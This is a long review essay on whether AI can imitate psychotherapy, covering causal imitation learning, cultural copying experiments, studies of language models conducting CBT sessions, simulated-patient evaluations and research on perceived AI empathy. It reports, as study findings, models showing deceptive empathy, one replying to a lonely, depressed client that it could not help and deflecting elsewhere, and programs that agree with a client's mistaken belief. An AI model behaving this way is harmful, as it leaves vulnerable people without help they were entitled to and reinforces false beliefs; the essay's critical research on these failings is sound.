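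A copyist does better with some evidence of what the therapist is responding to. Suppose clients' words correctly indicate whether they are composed 80% of the time, and the therapist in the recordings challenges 80% of the clients who sound composed. If a fitting move scores 1 and an unfitting one scores −1, a copyist who reproduces that percentage at random makes the fitting move in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases and averages 0.36. A copyist who always makes the therapist's most common move for clients who sound that way is right 80% of the time and averages 0.6. The less faithful copy is better here because the therapist varied her behaviour in response to something the copyist can't see.

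Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, worked out in general when this kind of failure occurs. Their main example is a car that learns from drone footage of a motorway. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail lights that the human drivers watch. In a simplified version where the human driver always does the right thing, the car that learned from the footage does so only half the time. This is the same result as in the composed-client example, on a scale from 0 to 1.

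Their test starts with a diagram of what influences what. If the learner can see everything the expert acts on, copying the expert's actions works. If it can't, we check every link between the expert's action and the result, other than the effect of the action itself. The learner is guaranteed to match the expert if and only if it can observe some set of facts that accounts for all those links, and it does so by copying what the expert does given those facts. If there is no such set, the diagram alone can't guarantee success however many recordings there are, although the data in a particular set of recordings sometimes make success possible.

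A hidden influence on the expert isn't always a problem. If a therapist chooses between two equally good examples because of something she read that morning, a copyist doesn't need to know what she read. The client's composure does matter, because it affects both what the therapist does and whether it helps. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same kind of test for whether cloning is feasible.

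A hidden fact may also matter only some of the time. Jamshidi, Akbari and Kiyavash (2023), in *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations*, discuss a learner who can't see the speed limit. The learner might copy the expert's average speed, which is too fast for a winding road and too slow for a motorway. In heavy traffic, the limit doesn't affect the expert's speed, so the learner can match it. Likewise, a copyist who can't tell whether clients are composed might still handle the parts of a session where it makes no difference, such as agreeing on the date of the next appointment.

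The learner can sometimes work out the hidden fact from what happened earlier. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes facts that the expert can see but the learner can't from disturbances that nobody can see. The facts the expert sees shape the expert's actions, so the history of a task contains clues to them. For example, a client's last ten answers may reveal how composed he is even if no single answer does.

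However, extra history made the driving clones worse. The record shows both how composed the client is and what the therapist has just been doing, and a copyist can learn to continue what the therapist was doing. More context therefore helps only if the learner uses the right parts of it.

Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) built a test that combines these difficulties in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*. A simulated ant-like robot has to cross a maze. The expert is given the direction the ant is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. While the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, systems that used the compass did about as well as those that ignored it, and sometimes better. When the wind changed, the systems that used the compass never reached the goal. In the smaller of two mazes, the expert succeeded 88% of the time and a clone that ignored the compass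 succeeded 78% of the time.

Clones that ignored the misleading cue still built up small errors. The same kind of clone achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in the small maze, 71% in a larger one, and 31% on a longer task with a humanoid robot. Two new methods, which also let the learner practise for itself, reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. But the researchers had to supply the diagram of causes, and nobody has a reliable one for psychotherapy.

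### Steps whose purpose nobody knows

Anthropologists have found good reasons to copy a practice without understanding it first. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan people in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter manioc, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape and grate it, wash it to separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them.

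Boiling manioc is enough to remove its bitter taste and prevent immediate illness. A cook who left out the other steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong. The remaining cyanide would harm her family over years, and she would have little reason to blame the cooking. The Portuguese took manioc to Africa without the processing methods, and chronic cyanide poisoning is still a problem in parts of the continent.

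The cook's experiment is a small dismantling study with too short a follow-up, a weakness that psychotherapy trials can also have. In the RESiLIENT trial, people who had learned two skills were slightly better off than people who had learned one, but this difference appeared only at the 26-week follow-up.

Children seem inclined to copy an action before they understand the reason for it. In 2005 the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it in a hole at the front. When the box was opaque, both species copied both steps. When the box was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, the chimpanzees tended to skip that step, but the children still copied it.

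Psychologists call this *over-imitation*. A child who copies every step will also learn to prepare manioc safely, even though over-imitation makes the children look less sensible than the chimpanzees in this experiment. Children may also copy to fit in or to follow what they take to be a rule, so the experiment doesn't show that they copy in order to preserve steps they don't understand.

Copying may preserve a good practice, but somebody has to improve it first. In 2019 Maxime Derex and his colleagues tested whether people can do that without understanding why the practice works. They asked people to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible by moving weights along its four spokes. Each person had five tries and could see how fast the wheel went. The next person in the chain saw the last two designs and their speeds. After five people, the wheels were considerably faster, but later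 participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster.

In other chains, participants also passed on a written theory of what made a wheel fast, but their wheels improved no faster. Speed depended on how far the weights were from the centre and whether their balance gave the wheel a good start. Most people's theories covered only one of these factors, and people who inherited a theory tried a narrower range of designs.

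This seems to conflict with the coffee-machine study, where a little explanation nearly doubled the robot's success. The results probably differ because the students were right about which objects mattered, while the wheel-makers were only partly right. Psychotherapists, like the wheel-makers, may be only partly right about what matters. Someone who copied only the steps that fit Beck's explanation of cognitive therapy might have left out behavioural activation, which worked as well on its own as the full therapy in Jacobson's trial.

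Traditions can also preserve useless or harmful steps. European doctors bled their patients for centuries, partly because many patients recovered anyway and people credited the treatment. Faithful copying keeps such steps along with the useful ones, so how well it works depends on the process that produced the practice.

### What a copyist of therapy would need

A copyist does best when she can see what the expert sees, but this matters less if the same action suits nearly everyone. Suppose 90% of clients need support and 10% need a challenge. A copyist who supports every client averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 when the clients were evenly split. This may be why fixed lessons on a phone and an acupuncturist's scripted warmth had some benefit. Most people with mild depression can use a lesson on doing more enjoyable things, and few patients object to sympathy. Copying should do worst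 when clients who look alike in the recordings need opposite responses.

For copying to succeed, the new situations must also resemble the recorded ones, including situations caused by the copyist's own mistakes. A copyist who learns from recordings of a calm, skilful therapist may have no examples of a client who is angry at being misunderstood, but will have to respond to one if the copyist's own misunderstanding angers a client. Recordings of trainees could be more useful for this than recordings of experts, as long as they also show a supervisor explaining what the trainee should have done next.

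Finally, results have to influence which actions people keep. In the wheel experiment, everyone saw the speed of every wheel within seconds. A transcript of a therapy session doesn't show whether the client was any better a month later, so a system trained to predict transcripts learns from the failures as readily as from the successes. Selecting the sessions of clients who improved would help only a little, because many people improve anyway, as the self-check group in the RESiLIENT trial did. The selected sessions would still contain many steps that had nothing to do with the improvement. Finding out which steps to keep would require dismantling studies with a long enough follow-up.

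## How do language models conduct a therapy session?

When someone tells a language model to act as a therapist, it asks sensible questions, reflects what the client has said and, with some help, keeps a session in order. It seldom starts an exercise or explains how a problem works, and it often fails to adapt to the particular client. Improving the instructions helped more in some studies than in others. In one, a description of therapists' techniques made little difference until researchers also made the model choose a technique before every reply.

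Most of these studies examine what the model does, not whether clients get better, and experts' ratings of human therapists only weakly predict improvement.

### Ten moves

In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) sorted what therapists do into ten *moves*. Most of the team work for Sword Health, a digital health company. The most common moves are *inquiry* (asking for information) and *shared understanding* (reflecting and validating what the client said). A therapist can also interpret, challenge a belief, explain how something works in general (*psychoeducation*), teach a skill during the session, or plan a concrete next step. The other three moves are setting goals, supporting the client's motivation, and discussing how the therapy itself is going.

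The labels depend on what a reply does, not how it is worded, so "What evidence supports that idea?" counts as a challenge even though it is phrased as a question. One reply can have several labels.

Five licensed psychologists who had not helped to write the list tested whether other people could use it. They labelled every therapist reply in 55 transcripts, 19 from human sessions and 36 from simulated ones. The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

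α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If one psychologist labels a reply as inquiry and another labels it as inquiry and challenge, they share one of two labels, which counts as half a disagreement. On the human transcripts, α averaged 0.63, so the psychologists disagreed about 37% as much as they would have by chance. A classifier built on the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agreed with the psychologists about as well as they agreed with one another, so the researchers used it to label everything else.

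Agreement was 0.71 for inquiry but only 0.34 for challenge, so the findings on challenge are less reliable. This limitation matters because an imitator is especially likely to misjudge when to challenge a client.

### Continuing a session and leading one

The researchers tested three models from 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra. In the first test, each model read a human therapy session up to the point where the clinician was about to speak, then wrote the next reply in the clinician's place. In the second, it led whole sessions with 40 invented patients, all played by another model, GPT-5.2, so its own replies helped create the situations it had to respond to.

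The table shows the percentage of replies that contained each move, averaged over the three models.

| Move | Clinicians | Models continuing clinicians' sessions | Models leading their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 27.4 | 64.4 | 46.0 |
| Shared understanding | 56.6 | 18.2 | 44.8 |
| Interpretation | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 |
| Teaching a skill | 8.3 | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| Psychoeducation | 5.4 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
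| Action planning | 4.3 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| Challenge | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.4 |

When the models continued a clinician's session, they taught skills almost as often as clinicians did, but they almost never taught them in sessions they ran themselves. An exercise usually takes several replies, so a model could continue one that the clinician had started, but it rarely started one itself. A researcher who had tested the models only on clinicians' sessions would have concluded that they were good at teaching skills. The driving clones that could see their own recent actions had a similar weakness.

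In one session led by a human clinician, a client had been putting off a decision about workers' pay rates. The clinician began an exercise by asking the client to picture having just announced the new rates. The models wrote 18 replies at the same point, and 16 of them only asked another question, such as what the worst outcome would be.

The models also planned at different times than clinicians did. A clinician might suggest a next step, go back to exploring the problem for more than 50 replies, and return to planning near the end. In one of its own sessions, GLM 5.2 started planning about halfway through and soon had the patient scheduled to sketch for ten minutes on Tuesday night and call the doctor on Wednesday. The simulated patient may have contributed to this, because it was instructed to question every suggestion over several messages.

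The models' instructions probably exaggerated the difference in questions and reflections. They limited each reply to two sentences and one action, said that a single question was enough, and told the model not to sound like "a therapist performing empathy." They listed asking, reflecting and proposing a focus as possible actions, but not teaching or explaining. The clinicians were also speaking aloud, where a lone "okay" is more natural than in a typed reply, and the labelling rules counted it as shared understanding.

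### Describing the moves or making the model choose one

Baldo and colleagues then tried to make the models behave more like the clinicians. They measured the difference with the *mean absolute deviation*:

deviation = average over all moves of |model's share − clinicians' share|

In one version, they added descriptions of all the moves to the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. In another, they turned each move into a *tool*, a function the model can call while it works. Tools usually do something such as search the web, but these recorded which move the model had chosen and returned a few sentences of advice on carrying it out.

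| Model | No list of moves | Moves described in the prompt | Moves as tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.49 | 9.17 | 7.53 |
| GLM 5.2 | 4.75 | 4.59 | 2.84 |
| GPT 5.6 Terra | 9.26 | 8.07 | 2.18 |
| Average | 7.83 | 7.28 | 4.18 |

The descriptions reduced the average deviation by 7%, and the tools reduced it by 47%. The tools helped some models much more than others, reducing the deviation by about three quarters for GPT 5.6 Terra and one fifth for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

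A model can therefore have a good description of a technique in its prompt and still hardly use the technique. But unlike the models with descriptions in the prompt, the model with tools had to choose at least one move before every reply and then received fresh advice just before it wrote. We would need a dismantling study to find out which of these differences mattered, for instance one in which the model has to choose a move but gets no advice.

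The improvement was also narrow. When the models continued human sessions, the tools cut inquiry from 64.4% of replies to 44.1% and raised shared understanding from 18.2% to 36.4%.

Those two changes account for about 90% of the reduction in the models' total distance from the clinicians. Psychoeducation rose from 0.8% to 1.1%, compared with 5.4% for the clinicians. In the sessions the models led, teaching a skill rose from 0.3% to 1.9%.

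A model can also match the clinicians' proportions but use moves with the wrong clients, like the copyist who challenged half his clients at random. Baldo and colleagues therefore compared individual replies too. They gave the models four attempts at each reply and checked whether any attempt contained a move that most of the psychologists had seen in the clinician's reply. At least one did 63% of the time with the tools and 55% without. This is a modest gain on a generous test, although a reply that differs from the clinician's may be just as good.

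Other researchers have had mixed results with instructions. In *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* (2025), Kim, Choi and colleagues found that detailed instructions brought a January 2024 version of GPT-4 closer to professional CBT. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (2026), Bedi, Bucur and colleagues gave five small models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B, relevant passages of CBT guidance before each reply. With the guidance, 26 of 30 average item scores fell on the CTRS, the CBT competence scale. But the models given guidance received only the last three turns of the conversation, while those without it received the session history, so the missing context may have lowered the scores.

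### A system that outscored human therapists

Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care, sells software that adds a layer of clinical reasoning to an existing language model. The company tested its own product in a randomised study, reported in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, March 2026).

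According to Limbic's summary, 227 people each had a live, unscripted session with a plain language model, the same model with the added layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4 (2023), Llama 3 (2024) and versions of Claude and Gemini. Twenty-two clinicians then rated anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who or what had conducted each session.

Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than plain models. A gain of that size would raise a score of 30 out of 66, for example, to 43, above the usual pass mark of 40. The improvement was similar for all four models, which suggests that the layer caused it. The models with the layer also scored higher than the human therapists.

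The clients' own ratings did not show the same advantage and were statistically indistinguishable for the AI and the human therapists. This may be because the CTRS rewards visible CBT technique, which experts look for and clients may not. The raters may also have guessed which transcripts came from a machine. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*, an August 2026 study, clinicians identified the source of written replies more often than expected by chance.

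Limbic also analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 people who used its app, some for general wellbeing in North America and others alongside human therapy in England's public health service. Over about ten weeks, 52% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less.

The difference is large, but people were not randomly assigned to high or low exposure. The layer was most active during structured therapy sessions, so people with high exposure had often done more of the therapy. They may have been more motivated and more likely to recover anyway. The comparison could also understate the layer's effect if the layer was most active for people who needed the most help. The randomised part of the study shows that the layer changed how models conducted a session, but it did not test whether this helped people recover.

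### Keeping to the structure and missing the client

In *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, Dolan (2026) describes how Arthur Herbener and his colleagues studied whole CBT sessions with a different system. Dolan identifies the model only as locally hosted. Each of 65 university students with mild or moderate distress, such as worry about giving presentations, spent 30 minutes with the chatbot. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts on the CTRS, and the researchers compared the scores with those of human therapists in 18 earlier studies.

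The chatbot averaged 38.1 points after adjustment, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists, and reached the pass mark in 30 of its 65 sessions. The result depended on the comparison group. According to *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, the chatbot did worse than therapists overall (*d* = −0.30), about as well as those in the six best studies (−0.08), and better than those in the five medium-quality studies (0.52).

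The chatbot did better than human therapists on general skills such as warmth and collaboration, but worse on skills specific to CBT, including finding a client's key beliefs, guiding clients to their own conclusions and fitting the strategy to the person. Herbener told Dolan that such chatbots show promise in following the treatment protocol but may have trouble adapting to different people.

The system's design partly explains how well the chatbot followed the protocol. A second model tracked the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot to move to the next phase of the session. The chatbot had no comparable help deciding what a particular student needed. The raters also knew they were scoring a machine, and the human scores came from other studies with different clients, so the comparison is rough.

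*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) found almost the opposite pattern of strengths. Three psychologists compared 27 text sessions by human peer counsellors with a language model's versions of the same sessions. The model followed CBT technique more closely, while the humans were more empathetic and collaborative. The two studies may disagree because the peer counsellors had only 25 to 40 hours of training, which made them easier to beat on technique than professional therapists. In both studies, though, the model adapted poorly to the individual.

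*How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined how language models behave in therapy sessions. From May 2023 to October 2024, seven peer counsellors wrote CBT prompts and tried them out in 110 sessions about their own problems, using versions of GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. Three psychologists also reviewed 27 simulated sessions. The researchers sorted the models' failings into 15 ethical violations under five themes: poor adaptation to context, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, unfair discrimination, and poor handling of safety and crises.

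Some violations came from applying CBT too rigidly. Models repeatedly classified quite different thoughts as "black-and-white thinking," a standard CBT category. When a user from the Global South was upset about a conflict with family values, a model recommended independence and personal boundaries. Others came from applying too little CBT. One simulated client believed that her father wished she had never been born, and the model expressed sympathy for her being a burden instead of examining the belief. When another client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed, the model replied that it couldn't help and suggested talking to someone else, without saying whom. One psychologist pointed out that this client had already described being rejected.

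These cases show that the failures happen, but not how often. The counsellors were looking for problems, and the models are now old. In the simulated sessions, the client's messages came from real conversations with a human counsellor, so the client could not respond to what the model said.

The psychologists also complained that the models wrote long replies and lectured clients. The models in Baldo and colleagues' study, which were instructed to write no more than two sentences, asked too many questions instead. A developer can correct either habit by changing the prompt, but it is harder to write a prompt that specifies when a particular client needs a question and when she needs an answer. *AI meets psychology* (2025) found a similar difference in seven models, including ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on structured tasks than on clinical reasoning that combined different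 information about a case.

### When the patient is a language model too

Researchers often use simulated patients because they can run hundreds of sessions cheaply without the risk of hurting a real patient. Liu (2025) tested AI therapists this way in *All Therapies Are Equal*, a graduate thesis at MIT.

GPT-4.1-mini played therapists from four schools: CBT, narrative therapy, psychodynamic therapy and solution-focused brief therapy, in which clients describe how life would look without the problem and build on what already works. Each therapist had two versions, one of which first reflected on what the patient might be thinking. The eight versions held 240 sessions in total with scripted AI patients.

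Solution-focused therapy produced the largest projected improvement on the PHQ-9 depression scale, about 4 points, and did significantly better than the other three. The extra reflection made no difference. Liu concluded that language models are good at carrying out brief, rule-based therapies.

The experiment can't show that this therapy would help people more. The PHQ-9 measures symptoms over the past two weeks, but a simulated patient hasn't lived through those weeks. The projected improvement after one session was larger than the average improvement in the RESiLIENT trial after six weeks with the best single skill. The ranking may also come from how each therapy uses language. If a therapist asks a simulated patient to describe a better life, the transcript will contain hopeful statements, and a projection based on it may show improvement.

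Evaluation becomes circular when one language model plays the therapist, another plays the patient and a third scores the session. All three have learned from similar text, so they are likely to reproduce the same assumptions about how therapy goes. Suppose the simulated patient's friend really has dropped him, and the therapist asks what else could explain the friend's silence. In written examples of CBT, clients usually find another explanation and feel better, so the simulated patient may do the same, though a real client in this position might feel worse. The scoring model then gives the session a high mark because it resembles a textbook exchange. The patient's improvement and the high score may both come from the same pattern in the training text, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

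Scores from a language model can also be too generous to be useful. In *Psy-Chronicle* (2026), GPT-4o rated 100 synthetic counselling sessions at an average of 4.90 out of 6 on the CTRS, equivalent to 54 out of 66. The average on six general items was 5.60, so close to the maximum that the scores barely separated one session from another. When Bedi and colleagues had GPT-4o rate licensed therapists in recorded role-plays, it gave them an average of 3.6 across six items. The two studies used different instructions and sessions, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to suspect that GPT-4o favours text that reads like a textbook session.

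Training can teach a language model to imitate another model's imitation of therapy. *Fine-Tuning Open-Weight Language Models to Deliver Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024) trained versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 on CBT transcripts written by another language model, then tested them on patients played by DeepSeek-V2.5. A model could do well in this test by learning how language models write therapy sessions.

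Human judges remove part of the circularity. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses the CTRS both to evaluate and to train chatbots. Two CBT practitioners labelled sessions for it without knowing which model had produced them, although both were co-authors. Baldo and colleagues checked their classifier against five psychologists. But human judges can't make a simulated patient react like a real one. Baldo and colleagues' simulated patients had to send at least 40 messages before they could leave, whereas a real client who feels misunderstood can leave at any time.

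## Can a machine supply relationship and expectation?

A real client, unlike a simulated one, forms an opinion of whoever or whatever is helping her, and in Wampold's contextual model that opinion is part of what makes therapy work. In experiments, chatbots can make people feel understood, often more than another person can. They have more trouble making people feel cared for, because people rate the same words as less caring when they think a machine wrote them. These experiments can't show whether a therapist's actual concern helps clients beyond the effect of their believing in it.

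### What each ingredient requires

The client whose friend hasn't answered her message is understood if the therapist or program has an accurate enough picture of her situation to give a fitting reply. Her belief that she is understood is a separate fact, about her, and it can be wrong. She may find a vague remark perceptive or reject an accurate one.

The belief that someone cares is the client's own, but it is about someone else's feelings. If she knows she is talking to a program and thinks programs have no feelings, she can't easily believe that it cares about her, however warm the words are. Expecting to improve is easier, because she can base it on a track record, as she might with a pill. For her and the program to agree on a task, such as ringing a friend before the next session, the program has to interpret the task as she does and ask about the call afterwards. Neither expecting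 to improve nor agreeing on a task requires the program to have feelings.

### ELIZA and its users

People can believe they are understood on very little evidence. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program he had written at MIT that answered typed sentences by rearranging them. It searched each sentence for keywords, chose the one with the highest rank, and tried the templates attached to it. One template was

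(any words) YOU (any words) ME.

ELIZA split "It seems that you hate me" into "it seems that," "you," "hate" and "me." The matching rule put the third part into a stock phrase, producing "What makes you think I hate you?" The rule worked equally well if the third part was "admire" or a nonsense word. When ELIZA found no keyword, it made a content-free remark or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

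ELIZA's best-known script imitated a Rogerian therapist, who mostly reflects clients' words back to them. Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because the listener can get away with seeming to know almost nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats," the patient assumes the psychiatrist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, as do the knowledge and insight the speaker attributes to the listener.

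In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recounts that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA and knew it was a machine, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few sentences to it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*, users still felt a sense of intimacy even after he explained that ELIZA understood nothing they said.

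These are anecdotes, and they don't show that anyone's troubles eased. Weizenbaum also told users to imagine they were talking to a psychiatrist, and the replies deteriorated quickly when users dropped the role. He expected the illusion to have limits, and wrote that people excuse a partner's odd remarks, but that their whole image of the partner may crumble when the excuses become too strained.

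Weizenbaum left open the possibility that machines could understand. He argued that even people never fully understand each other, since that would require sharing a whole life's experience, so we should ask whether understanding is good enough for a given purpose. ELIZA's understanding was good enough to keep a conversation going but not to choose a treatment. A client who typed "I am lonely" would get the same question back whether her friend was working nights or had ended the friendship.

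### The same words under a different label

Language models write much better replies than ELIZA did, so researchers have tried to separate the effect of the words from the effect of knowing who wrote them. In a 2 × 2 study, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a complex situation they faced and received a reply written by either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat, and labelled as written by either a human or an AI. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than the human ones, but people felt less heard when the label said AI, whoever had written the reply. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* points out that when the labels were truthful, human and AI replies made people feel about equally heard.

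Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 people, using only AI replies but varying whether they were labelled as human or AI. In the first, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds while either an AI or another participant supposedly wrote back. People who thought a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic (*d* = 0.34). Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al.*, repeated the experiment as a class project with a different model and 272 people, and found a *d* of 0.47. The AI label lowered ratings, but people who believed an AI had replied still rated the reply above 8 out of 10 on average.

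The label's effect depended on what the reply offered. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* summarises a later study in the series where researchers told the model to emphasise one aspect of empathy. Replies that emphasised understanding got almost the same ratings under both labels, while those that emphasised shared feeling or concern were rated higher when labelled as human. People seem willing to believe that a machine understands their situation, but not that it shares their feelings or cares about them. Some participants even chose to wait for a human to read what they had written, though they would get no reply.

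The label may matter less to readers who aren't personally involved. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked 641 people to rate advice written for someone else facing a breakup. GPT-4's advice scored higher than human advice for overall quality (*d* = 0.41) and for recognising the other person's emotions (0.50), and labelling the advice as human or AI made no statistically significant difference. There may still be a small penalty for the AI label, since readers gave GPT-4's advice an average of 4.13 out of 5 under a human label and 3.91 under an AI label. The researchers also selected the texts that looked most human, which may have weakened the AI label's effect.

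In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, about 1,050 people rated medical advice as more reliable (*d* = 0.28) and more empathic (0.27) when its label named a human author. Advice labeled "human + AI" was rated no higher than advice labeled as coming from an AI alone. A client who finds a program's advice less reliable may also expect less benefit from following it.

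However, the wording of a response can affect people's ratings more than its label does. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a pooled estimate from 19 effect sizes, in which people rated AI text as more empathic than human text by 0.54. That is larger than the label penalty of 0.34 in Rubin's first study, although the two figures come from different experiments, so we can't simply subtract one from the other.

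Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, let people choose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and labelled every reply truthfully. In three studies with imagined situations, people chose a human 57% to 62% of the time. Yet they rated the AI replies higher, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale in the first two studies. The gap shrank to about 0.2 in the third, which used human replies that earlier raters had judged highly empathic or that trained crisis responders had written. The researchers report the same pattern in people who asked for replies about their own lives. But people rated only the replies they had chosen, and they may have chosen the AI when they were most open to it.

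Most of these ratings concern a single reply, while therapy goes on for weeks. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* identifies one sequence of moves, including validating a feeling and paraphrasing, that matched 83% to 90% of the models' replies in the main sample. Human replies were more varied. A client might be grateful for such a reply the first time but recognise the formula by the tenth. Weizenbaum's warning about the crumbling image would then apply.

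### What an alliance score means for a chatbot

Herbener and Damholdt cite interviews in which users described their chatbots as genuinely understanding and caring about them. In Limbic's randomised study, clients' ratings of the AI systems and the human therapists were statistically indistinguishable. *A narrative review of the active ingredients in psychotherapy* (Herbener, Klincewicz and Damholdt, 2024) found 17 studies relevant to how therapy by conversational agents works. Relationships were one of the main themes, but the reviewers thought that problems with the studies' methods limited what could be learned from them.

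A high alliance score would also be hard to interpret. A client can sensibly say that she and a chatbot agree on what she should work on. But the questionnaire's bond items concern mutual liking and trust. A client who says that her chatbot likes her may believe that it has feelings, or that it writes as though it did, or she may just find the app pleasant.

For scores to be comparable, people with equally strong bonds must be equally likely to give each answer:

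P(answer | bond strength, human therapist) = P(answer | bond strength, chatbot).

An alliance questionnaire has *measurement invariance* if the same score indicates an equally strong bond with a chatbot as with a human therapist. If people agree more readily that a chatbot is patient with them because it never looks bored, the same score could indicate a weaker bond. Researchers can partly check this by testing whether answers to different items correlate in the same way for chatbots and human therapists. Even if they do, a good alliance with a chatbot may not predict improvement as it does with a human therapist. Herbener and Damholdt warn against the *jingle fallacy*, the assumption that two things are alike because they share a name, and apply the warning to the word "psychotherapy".

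Scoring the bond from transcripts avoids the client's wording problem, but a transcript may not show how close the client feels. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used language models to score 1,573 sessions of human therapy, including four bond items from an alliance scale. Clients disclosed slightly more after an empathic or exploratory remark, but rapport in the previous session did not predict how much they disclosed. That may be because the therapist's latest remark matters more for openness than the relationship built up so far, or because the transcripts didn't capture the relationship. The scores agreed well with those of human raters, but the raters were reading transcripts too. The sessions also came from only 37 clients.

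### Herbener and Damholdt's two gaps

Herbener and Damholdt predict that therapy by machine can fall short even if the machine says everything a good therapist would. They call one reason the *genuineness gap*. People form their view of themselves partly from how others seem to see them. Suppose a client tells her therapist something shameful, expecting contempt, and the therapist accepts her. She may infer that someone now knows the worst about her and likes her anyway, so perhaps she is likeable. If she knows that a chatbot has no opinion of her, the same words from it don't support that inference.

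The *credibility gap* concerns the therapist's standing in society. Clients' idea of a therapist is formed by things like licences, diplomas and consulting rooms, and a program may not fit that idea however well it performs. Clients may then expect less improvement, follow less of the advice and do less work between sessions.

Both gaps depend on what the client believes, so they should vary from person to person. They should be narrower for people who readily attribute minds to machines, who may include many lonely or socially anxious people. Credibility can also grow. Herbener and Damholdt suggest that years of official recognition may explain why patients now like internet CBT almost as much as face-to-face therapy. They propose that a human therapist deliver the first sessions and then hand some of the work to the program, so that the therapist's credibility carries over to it. A machine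 may even have an advantage with clients who fear a human's prejudice, and several studies have found that people disclose more freely to machines.

The support for this framework is indirect, as its authors acknowledge. In one study they cite, a chatbot's empathetic remarks tended to make it seem less authentic. In another, people who did not implicitly attribute consciousness to a chatbot found its support less helpful. Neither finding shows that patients recover less. The gaps should also matter less where the relationship contributes little to the benefit. In the RESiLIENT trial, for example, people learned to sleep better from an app that did not resemble a friend.

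### Does anyone have to care?

Some researchers think that a relationship with a machine is only apparent. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes the view that patients benefit only if they sense that the carer has real feelings about their joy and suffering. The psychologist Charles Gelso, whose idea of the real relationship Wampold adopted, also requires *realism*, meaning that each person sees the other accurately. By that definition, a client who believes her chatbot is fond of her does not have a real relationship with it, however strongly she feels one, because she is mistaken about the chatbot.

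Others think that what matters is whether the client feels cared for, comforted and validated, whatever the source. Wenger and colleagues set out this case. A machine also doesn't tire of listening. Kaptchuk's acupuncture trial gives this side some support, since scripted sympathy made patients feel better, though the practitioners may have meant what they said.

The two sides disagree about less than it seems. Even someone who thinks that only the felt relationship matters can accept that patients must *sense* real feeling, because that is a claim about what patients believe. The two sides disagree about whether care has any value apart from its effect on that belief. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?* argues that it can, because a parent's empathy is valuable whether or not the child thinks it is genuine. Similarly, a therapist who cares might ring a patient who has missed an appointment, or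 tell him something he doesn't want to hear.

Machines may be weakest at corrective feedback. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, a system built to make people feel understood may struggle to give it. For example, a client who wrongly believed that his friend despised him could feel completely understood by a program that agreed.

### What would separate the two views

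The label experiments can't settle this dispute because they keep the words fixed, so a writer's feelings can affect the reader only through the label. Any other benefit of care would have to come from changes in what the therapist does. A test therefore has to let the therapist and the machine behave differently, and follow real clients long enough to see whether their symptoms change.

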